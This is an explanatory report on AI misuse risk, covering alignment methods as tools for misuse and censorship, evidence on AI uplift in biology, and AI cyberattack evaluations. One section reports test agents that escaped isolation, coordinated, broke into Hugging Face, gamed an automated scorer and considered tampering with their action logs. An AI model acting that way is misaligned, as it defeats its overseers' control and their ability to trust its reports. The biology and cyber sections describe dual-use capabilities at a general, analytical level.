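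A system's degree of agency, roughly how far it pursues goals on its own over long periods, may have a similar effect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a highly agentic AGI that aimed to resist misuse would mostly succeed. A less agentic one would be less likely to seize power, but it also couldn't resist people who tried to misuse it. They doubt that developers would choose the resistant version, since few people want an assistant that obstructs them. For today's much less capable agents, greater agency seems to make misuse worse, because an agent can carry out a harmful task for its user.

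### What alignment techniques make easier

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of several ways developers can change a model's behaviour. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the original model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. The procedure works whatever the people prefer, so the developer can change the result by choosing different people or giving them different instructions.

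Constitutional training replaces much of this human feedback with written principles. A language model judges answers against these principles, and the developer trains on its judgments. In representation engineering, researchers instead work on a model's internal activity. They find patterns that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them to change the model's behavior.

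Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that each technique could increase the risk of misuse. Some steps in their argument rest on other researchers' experiments, and the rest are predictions.

| Technique | Access it requires | What experiments support | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Permission to train the model further, or a copy of its parameters | A small amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour that a developer put in. | Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to pass on dangerous information, even with harmlessness training as a counterweight. |
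| Constitutional training | The same | Feedback from a model can replace much of the human feedback. | Cheaper training will help people with bad aims build the systems they want. |
| Editing internal representations | The model's internal activity, which outsiders can reach only if the parameters are open or stolen | The same kind of edit can make a model more honest or less honest. | Finer control over AGI would make catastrophic misuse more likely. |

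The argument's main inference is that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because alignment techniques make AI systems predictable and useful. This is plausible, since an assistant that ignores half its instructions would be little help to someone trying to misuse it. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ran no experiments of their own, call the matter "necessarily speculative", and looked at only a few techniques in a field that changes quickly.

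An experiment on current models could test at least part of the claim. Researchers could have novices use three versions of one model on a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. Suppose 10% of the novices succeed with a version that has had no alignment training, 60% with a version trained only to be helpful, and 25% with a version trained to be both helpful and harmless. Harmlessness training would then have prevented more than half of the successes, but the full alignment process would still have raised the success rate from 10% to 25%. Both defenders of the safeguards and people worried about the tradeoff could cite this result, because they would be comparing the finished model with different versions.

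Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced constitutional training, acknowledges that its methods "have a dual use", because making it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". The paper suggests that the supervised part of the process, in which a model learns from example answers, might be especially accessible because it doesn't need an efficient system for reinforcement learning. It also warns that if developers need less human feedback, they may release models that no person has tested or observed thoroughly. The researchers expected these risks but did not measure them, though they had little reason to exaggerate the dangers of their own method.

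This tradeoff doesn't mean that developers should give up on alignment, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't recommend doing so. Even a technique that was certain to increase misuse could be worth having if it reduced the risk of a takeover by more. Some work, such as research on robustness, may also avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone gives it strange or deceptive inputs. This doesn't directly make the system more useful to someone who takes control of it, although it would make badly chosen goals harder to correct.

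### Refusal as part of alignment

Many developers would object that alignment requires more than obedience. They train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and harmlessness requires a model to withhold dangerous information even when it is true and the user wants it. On this view, a perfectly aligned model would refuse to help a poisoner. A written constitution can state this requirement explicitly.

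This is a good reply to the idea that better alignment always means more obedience. It also fits how companies train models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, resisted harmful requests even from its designers. People get around refusals in current models by exploiting conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, but that is a failure of today's training, and a model whose training has succeeded completely is a harder test.

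A perfectly aligned model would still have to act on what it knows, and a dishonest user can leave out the facts that would reveal his purpose (the missing-context argument). When refusing everyone would do more harm than good, as with requests for workplace emails, even a model that cares about everyone will unknowingly help some fraudsters. More alignment wouldn't help, because the model already has the right aims and lacks only information.

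Harmlessness training can prevent a lot of misuse, including many of the worst cases, but that doesn't mean a perfectly aligned model is safe from misuse.

### When the operator chooses the values

How well refusal protects people also depends on the values behind it. Whoever trains the model decides what counts as harmful, and that could be a company with its own agenda or a government that wants to silence its critics. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann make this argument in *Position*, where they describe alignment methods as a toolkit for censorship and manipulation. For example, a model can be taught to withhold the history of a massacre with the same training that teaches it to withhold bomb-making instructions.

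Every kind of alignment suppresses some output, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to distinguish misuse from ordinary moderation. They admit that societies disagree about where to draw the line, for example on hate speech, so they limit their discussion to uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, or that serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

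Their best evidence comes from China, where rules introduced in 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". The country's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe. Companies also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This has the same form as ordinary safety work, where a developer elsewhere might use a similar set of prompts about weapons.

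An operator can change what a model says at three stages. Removing material from the training data is expensive, but the model then can't repeat that material unless someone supplies it later. Further training is cheaper, and its effects last unless more training undoes them. The cheapest method leaves the model itself unchanged and controls it while it runs, with hidden instructions or a filter on its answers. Ball and Hackemann cite journalists who watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

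Private owners can do this too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, and its tone soon changed. Ball and Hackemann report that the changes apparently came from Grok's hidden instructions. Some of the updates also led it to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust death toll. Crude controls may be hard to use even for the owner, but a more precise technique might have kept the political slant without the side effects that drew attention to it, making the manipulation harder to notice.

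Censorship can also spread unintentionally. Western models have shown signs of self-censorship when prompted in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship has shaped the Chinese text available for training. In that case the developer's alignment work isn't to blame, and fixing the problem would require the developer to notice what is missing.

These examples show that people already use alignment methods for political control. They are weaker evidence that better alignment makes this control worse, since some of the methods are as simple as keyword lists. Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments have other tools, including banning a model. However, users can easily notice a ban, while they may keep trusting a model that quietly gives slanted answers. Another objection is that laws and courts prevent such abuse, at least in democracies. Ball and Hackemann think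 this requires governments that are willing and able to enforce the rules, and they note that American free-speech law might protect a company that slants its own model.

People who argue for auditing more than alignment don't want alignment research to stop, because unaligned models cause harm too. Instead, they want independent auditors to see how developers set a model's values, and tests that work without the developer's cooperation. Those tests matter most when the developer, or the state that regulates it, misuses the model.

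### The same skills without a malicious user

Misuse and misalignment have different causes but can draw on the same capability, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test its models' ability to exploit software flaws. It had intentionally reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models escaped the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though nobody had asked them to attack either company.

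Several organisations investigated. Hugging Face published its own account, and OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI also gave access to researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what those researchers found during six days at OpenAI's premises. The researchers received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment.

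About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to get a passing score anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

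The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because they expected it to help the group cheat. At least a fifth of the agents they studied also expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the scorer rather than people. These findings make the agents look less innocent than OpenAI suggested when it said early on that the models acted without malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's account similarly told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

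The investigation focused on the week from July 7 to July 13 and didn't examine earlier incidents or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but Wijk and colleagues say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI's own report covered some of the earlier history. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company on June 27, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

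In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The incident was therefore a case of misalignment, though OpenAI's mistakes in setting the tasks and containing the agents also contributed. But the models used skills that a criminal would want too. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* draws separate lessons for security, including a warning that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents, and for alignment, including the tendency of models to seek high scores by unintended means.

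The remedies for misuse and misalignment overlap only in part. Better isolation and faster responses to alarms could limit the damage whether a person or a model started the attack. A filter for malicious requests would have found nothing, because OpenAI had asked only for solutions to a test. Checking the customer's identity wouldn't have helped either, since the customer was OpenAI. But teaching the models not to cheat on tests wouldn't stop a criminal from asking them to break into a company.

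OpenAI reports that the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the setup and instructions of the public ChatGPT product, according to CyberScoop. This self-reported figure is encouraging about unprompted attacks, but it doesn't measure what happens when a user wants an attack. The models can still carry one out, so the outcome then depends on whether the model recognises and refuses the request, or whether someone has already blocked that user's access.

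## What does the evidence from biology show?

AI already helps biologists with research, and it makes people with no training much better at answering difficult questions about viruses. It is less clear whether AI helps those people do laboratory work. The largest trial, which tested models from mid-2025, found no clear effect but was too small to rule out an important one.

### What biologists gain

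Many problems in biology involve testing a huge number of variations, which suits automation. OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells, a method companies use in drug development and diagnostics. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the measurements to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, a gram of the test protein cost $422, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

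People did much of this work. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the human team chose the problem and set the limits of the search. The largest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and tools for analysing data, but the team improved two of the ingredients at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of that improvement was due to GPT-5.

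Biologists also use specialised design models trained on proteins or genetic sequences rather than mainly on ordinary text. One, RFdiffusion, generates new protein structures to meet a stated requirement. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), such models can design proteins that are very different from any known natural protein and still work when researchers test them.

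### Novices and experts

Chatbots and design models create different risks. A chatbot can explain a procedure and answer follow-up questions, so the main concern is that more people could attempt work that used to require a trained biologist. A design model produces a structure or a sequence, which is of little use to someone who can't make or test it, so the main concern is that a skilled team could make something no one could make before.

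Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that even a relatively lightweight model can design new viruses if its developers adapt it with detailed biological data. A size threshold like the one in the 2023 executive order can miss such a model.

How much risk AI adds depends on who it helps. Suppose it multiplies any dangerous project's chance of success by 1.5. A novice's chance of 1 in 10,000 would rise to 1.5 in 10,000, while an expert team's chance of 1 in 10 would rise to 1.5 in 10. The expert team's increase is 1,000 times as large. There are many more novices than expert teams, and AI may not help both equally. Most of the published experiments measure novices, so they can't settle how much AI would help an expert team.

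### A trial in a real laboratory

The first studies, including one each from RAND and OpenAI in 2024, tested planning rather than laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) classify both as written exercises in planning procedures or looking up information. Anwar and colleagues reviewed the early evidence in 2024 and found none of it conclusive.

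Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

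Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together modelled how researchers make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The organisers gave safety training and stated the goals but did not provide instructions or explain the equipment. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

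The researchers' main measure, chosen before the trial, was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The results are statistically compatible with anything from AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

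The researchers therefore ran another analysis after the trial, combining results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For example, if 10% of novices could complete a task without AI, the best estimate is that about 14% could complete it with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. The interval includes both 1, which would mean no difference, and 2, so the analysis doesn't establish an effect or rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. That is suggestive, but an analysis that researchers choose after seeing disappointing data deserves less weight than the one they planned.

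There were other signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People who get further may finish if they have more time.

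The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project. But they could use AI only during sessions, had just four hours of training in using it, and couldn't ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders named in the paper. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

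### Biology on a screen

A study published in the same month seems to point the other way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. The researchers, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, used eight sets of problems, some multiple-choice and others that required writing code. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

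Ten participants had no scientific background. They worked through the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each worked under one condition, usually on a single long task.

Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI.

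| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Task | Hands-on work over eight weeks | Written, multiple-choice and coding problems |
| Result without AI | 6.6% completed the central tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Result with AI | 5.2% completed the central tasks | Over 17% accuracy |

Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. Zhang and colleagues did not give the experts AI, so this comparison doesn't show how much AI would help them.

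AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that contained the key information, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, AI helps novices partly by finding the right source, which a friend with a biology degree could also do. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set, and models sometimes refused to answer, so this isn't very strong evidence.

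The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using AI. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but a novice who doubts a correct answer can easily replace it with a wrong one.

This study also has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, although each answered many. A few participants found some of the questions online, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. The effect is probably too large for these problems to account for all of it. Zhang and colleagues also argue that AI may be removing the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something. The study didn't test this, because its participants never entered a laboratory.

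### Wrong advice

Laboratory work takes manual skill that comes with practice, which a chatbot can't supply. Judging by the records of the laboratory trial, this seems to explain only part of the difference between the two studies.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations and notebooks. It looks closely at DNA assembly. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. These choices can be made entirely on a computer, so AI should have been able to help.

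Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on step was 41%. The original analysis implied a rate of 21% because it included all 56 people counted as having requested the right materials, many of whom had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

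If all 56 had started with the right choices and done as well as the people who did, about 23 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, bad advice seems to have mattered a lot. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

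A weakness of this kind can disappear with the next model. Practical inexperience is a more lasting obstacle, since even a model that gives perfect instructions can't do the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

### From the screen to the bench

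Novices often miss mistakes in a model's advice that a biologist could catch. Experts write exam questions clearly and include the relevant facts, but participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask and what to tell the model, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Those with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone else handle living cells helps people learn to do it.

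*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found the same problem in medicine. Given descriptions of patients, models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. These models were also older, but the study shows that much of a model's knowledge can fail to reach the person using it.

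Laboratory work also requires a series of decisions, each based on the result of the last experiment. A wrong choice early on can waste weeks, far more than the single mark lost for a wrong answer in an exam. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey of the field by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that professional researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. The gap therefore isn't confined to novices.

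### Newer models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. Researchers do not seem to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. These trials are slow, though not especially expensive by the standards of AI research. METR (2026) puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. By the time a trial this slow is published, companies will usually have replaced the models it tested.

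Computer-based tests are quicker to run, and 2026 models do better on them than earlier models did. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, according to Hindustan Times. That is about the same as teams of leading virologists score, and roughly twice the score of novices using mid-2025 models.

The newest models do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 tasks built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents received the evidence available at a particular moment and had to propose the next step. Graders checked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

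The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. However, one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An expert who knows what hint to give may therefore get much more out of these models than a novice. The test comes from Gamow Labs, a company looking for partners for this work. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the scoring may penalise a sensible choice that the laboratory did not make.

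In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a similar test of more routine work, with 100 tasks that require agents to interpret raw experimental data. The company created it because existing tests often use charts and images chosen for publication, which can leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that laboratory staff deal with every day.

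These tests give some reason to expect more uplift than Hong and colleagues measured, but they can't show how much more. A 2026 model might help many of the people who chose the wrong DNA pieces choose the right ones, but those people might then fail at the next physical step.

### Viruses designed by AI

The strongest evidence on specialised design models comes from viruses that infect bacteria, known as bacteriophages or phages. Phages don't infect people, and doctors may one day use them against infections that antibiotics can no longer treat.

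In August 2026, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues) reported the first complete phage genomes designed by generative AI. The team, led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns from genetic sequences much as a language model learns patterns from text. The team based its designs on ΦX174, a small natural phage that scientists have studied for decades.

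The models generated thousands of candidates, and the researchers selected nearly 300. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they made 285 of these, and 16 produced working phages. Some of the 16 beat the natural phage in direct competition, and a mixture of the new phages killed three strains of bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one. One used a protein from a distant branch of evolution to package its DNA, so the models did more than make small changes to the natural phage.

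In the drug-design experiment by Urbina and colleagues, the dangerous molecules existed only as predictions. Hie's team went further by making and testing its designs. But people chose the template, filtered the candidates and did the laboratory work, so a novice with the same models could not have got a working virus just by asking for one.

Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that the team left disease-causing viruses out of the models' training data, out of concern that the models might design something harmful to people. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* describes the excluded group as viruses that can infect complex organisms. The success with phages therefore doesn't show that these models could design a human virus.

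No one has published a study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers then confirmed that it worked, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Designing a human virus is probably much harder than designing a phage. ΦX174 is tiny and very well understood, and researchers could safely test hundreds of variants on bacteria in a dish to find the one in 18 that worked. Someone designing a human virus would have no comparably easy way to test designs. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that better models and more automated laboratories are making it easier to turn a design into a physical result.

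In a commentary published with the phage study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for a legal requirement to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. They don't think voluntary checks are enough. Existing screening systems can compare an order with databases of known threats, but a sequence with no close natural relative may not match anything in them. Researchers don't yet know how often these systems would miss a dangerous new design.

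### What developers claim

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Companies can reasonably act on that possibility, but being unable to rule it out doesn't show that the models would help, or measure how much they would help.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the models' tests and safeguards. In it, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model could help such attackers considerably without enabling them to make a new kind of weapon. The judgment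 depends on how much help Anthropic considers enough to cross the threshold.

The definitions can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing verdicts from before and after the update has to check whether a difference comes from the model, the threshold, or both.

The same report disclosed a failure in Anthropic's safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the company's bioweapons filters had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders who had relied on the February verdict had incomplete information.

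Independent research supports the claim that models have expert-level knowledge of biology. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for building viruses and bacteria, and the virology scores and the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues are further evidence. None of this confirms Anthropic's judgement about CB-1 or CB-2, which concerns how far a model would help someone obtain and use a weapon. Public evidence on that question is scarce, partly because nobody can ethically run the most direct test.

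Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Their support could give the lab much better access to models than most outside researchers have, which might let it check more, but it would also be examining companies that help pay for it.

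### Materials, skill and intent

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to a biological attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and must want to cause mass death.

The laboratory trial gives some support to the point about materials. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and everything in it, and about 95% of their participants still failed. A real attacker would also have to obtain all of this without attracting attention, and although AI can suggest what to buy, it can't make a supplier send it. This is a good reason to think that uplift at individual tasks overstates the change in overall risk, at least for novices. It is much less reassuring about people who already work in a laboratory, and it depends on suppliers checking their customers, which is why Inglesby and Hanke want the law to require such checks.

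Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly virus "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells". Researchers have to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change, a skill they learn mostly through experience.

The strongest counterargument is that models have become good at this kind of troubleshooting, at least in writing. Some practical skills may also be easier to learn than experts assumed. More than half of the internet group in the laboratory trial learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, far more than the organisers had expected. This weakens the claim that tacit knowledge keeps novices out, but it also means that AI is less responsible when novices succeed. Robotic laboratories could eventually replace some manual skills, although their owners can see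 what customers order.

Intent is harder to study. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. They were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). The same research could have helped develop a vaccine. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* adds that the scientists had concealed the purpose of their work, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that they wanted a weapon.

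These cases also provide little evidence about uplift. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a dangerous virus. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that Anthropic's filters had kept the researcher from its more capable models, and that the company itself estimated the uplift as limited. Anthropic's own assessment is also that its older models couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that this is no longer true of its newer ones.

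Sceptics are right that very few people want to cause a pandemic, and the five cases don't show otherwise. But those few might not be typical novices. A trained biologist with access to a laboratory already has the materials and most of the skill, so advice may be a larger share of what they lack. No published trial has measured how much a 2026 model would help such a person.

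## What does the evidence from cybersecurity show?

In cybersecurity, an AI agent can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and run that code itself, whereas in biology people still have to carry out most of what a model suggests. Tests from 2026 show this ability improving very quickly, and both defenders and attackers already use it. The tests are weaker evidence of what agents can do against well-defended organisations, and there is too little public data to say with confidence whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

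### Finding and fixing flaws

Firefox provides one of the better-documented cases of AI helping defenders. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity and had already fixed most of the 22. Mozilla's confirmation matters because a model can easily write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.

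Anthropic also had the model try to exploit the flaws. In several hundred attempts, it exploited only two, in a test version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. A model that finds many flaws but can exploit few of them helps defenders more than attackers.

That gap had narrowed by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in each target, and had a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours and on the browser in 29. The experts then realised that the browser version they had tested lacked some of the public release's protections, so Astra spent another 12 hours adapting the attack until it worked on the public release.

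OpenAI next asked Astra to write reports and repairs for the flaws, and sent the findings to the maintainers. It hasn't named the products because some systems may still be unrepaired. That is sensible, but outsiders can't count the flaws or see which repairs the maintainers accepted. The security company Irregular also tested Astra, in cooperation with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes more new flaws that Irregular found in a widely used open-source database, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular was testing Astra's ability to attack, but it also reported the flaws to the affected companies so that they can repair them.

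### A simulated attack on a company

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed measurements of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

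Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish the simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The later version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment.

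| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Did not finish |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true rate between about 11% and 60%, so the increase from three to six could be chance. The second simulation is further evidence that the later version was better. GPT-5.5's result also shows that progress wasn't confined to one company, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* points out.

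A long attack can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model has the same independent chance of completing each of 32 steps and gets only one try at each. With a 95% chance per step, it finishes the whole attack about 19% of the time, since

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19.$$

If a model has a 98% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, it finishes the attack 52% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can often try again, but small gains in reliability can still greatly increase the number of completed attacks. This is one reason to look at the average number of steps completed as well as the number of completed attacks.

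The Last Ones has no active defenders and little of the security software companies often use. The model also isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access, and couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Measuring the pace

To measure progress, AISI uses a larger set of short exercises, each testing a particular skill such as finding a weakness in a website. It estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, then calculates the exercise length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes.

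In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. If $h_0$ is the starting length and $d$ the doubling time in months, the length after $t$ months is

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}.$$

The length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. Over three years the factors would be about 23 and 200, so a long-range forecast depends heavily on the doubling time chosen. AISI says its trend describes past models and isn't a forecast.

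The measurements have limits too. Only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have tried them under timed conditions. AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long most of the exercises would take. Leaving out any one model changes the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check doesn't address problems with the exercises.

The test is also nearly too easy for the newest models. Mythos Preview solved the six longest exercises on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length. The results are still good evidence of rapid progress, but they can't show exactly how capable the best models are.

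### A harder network

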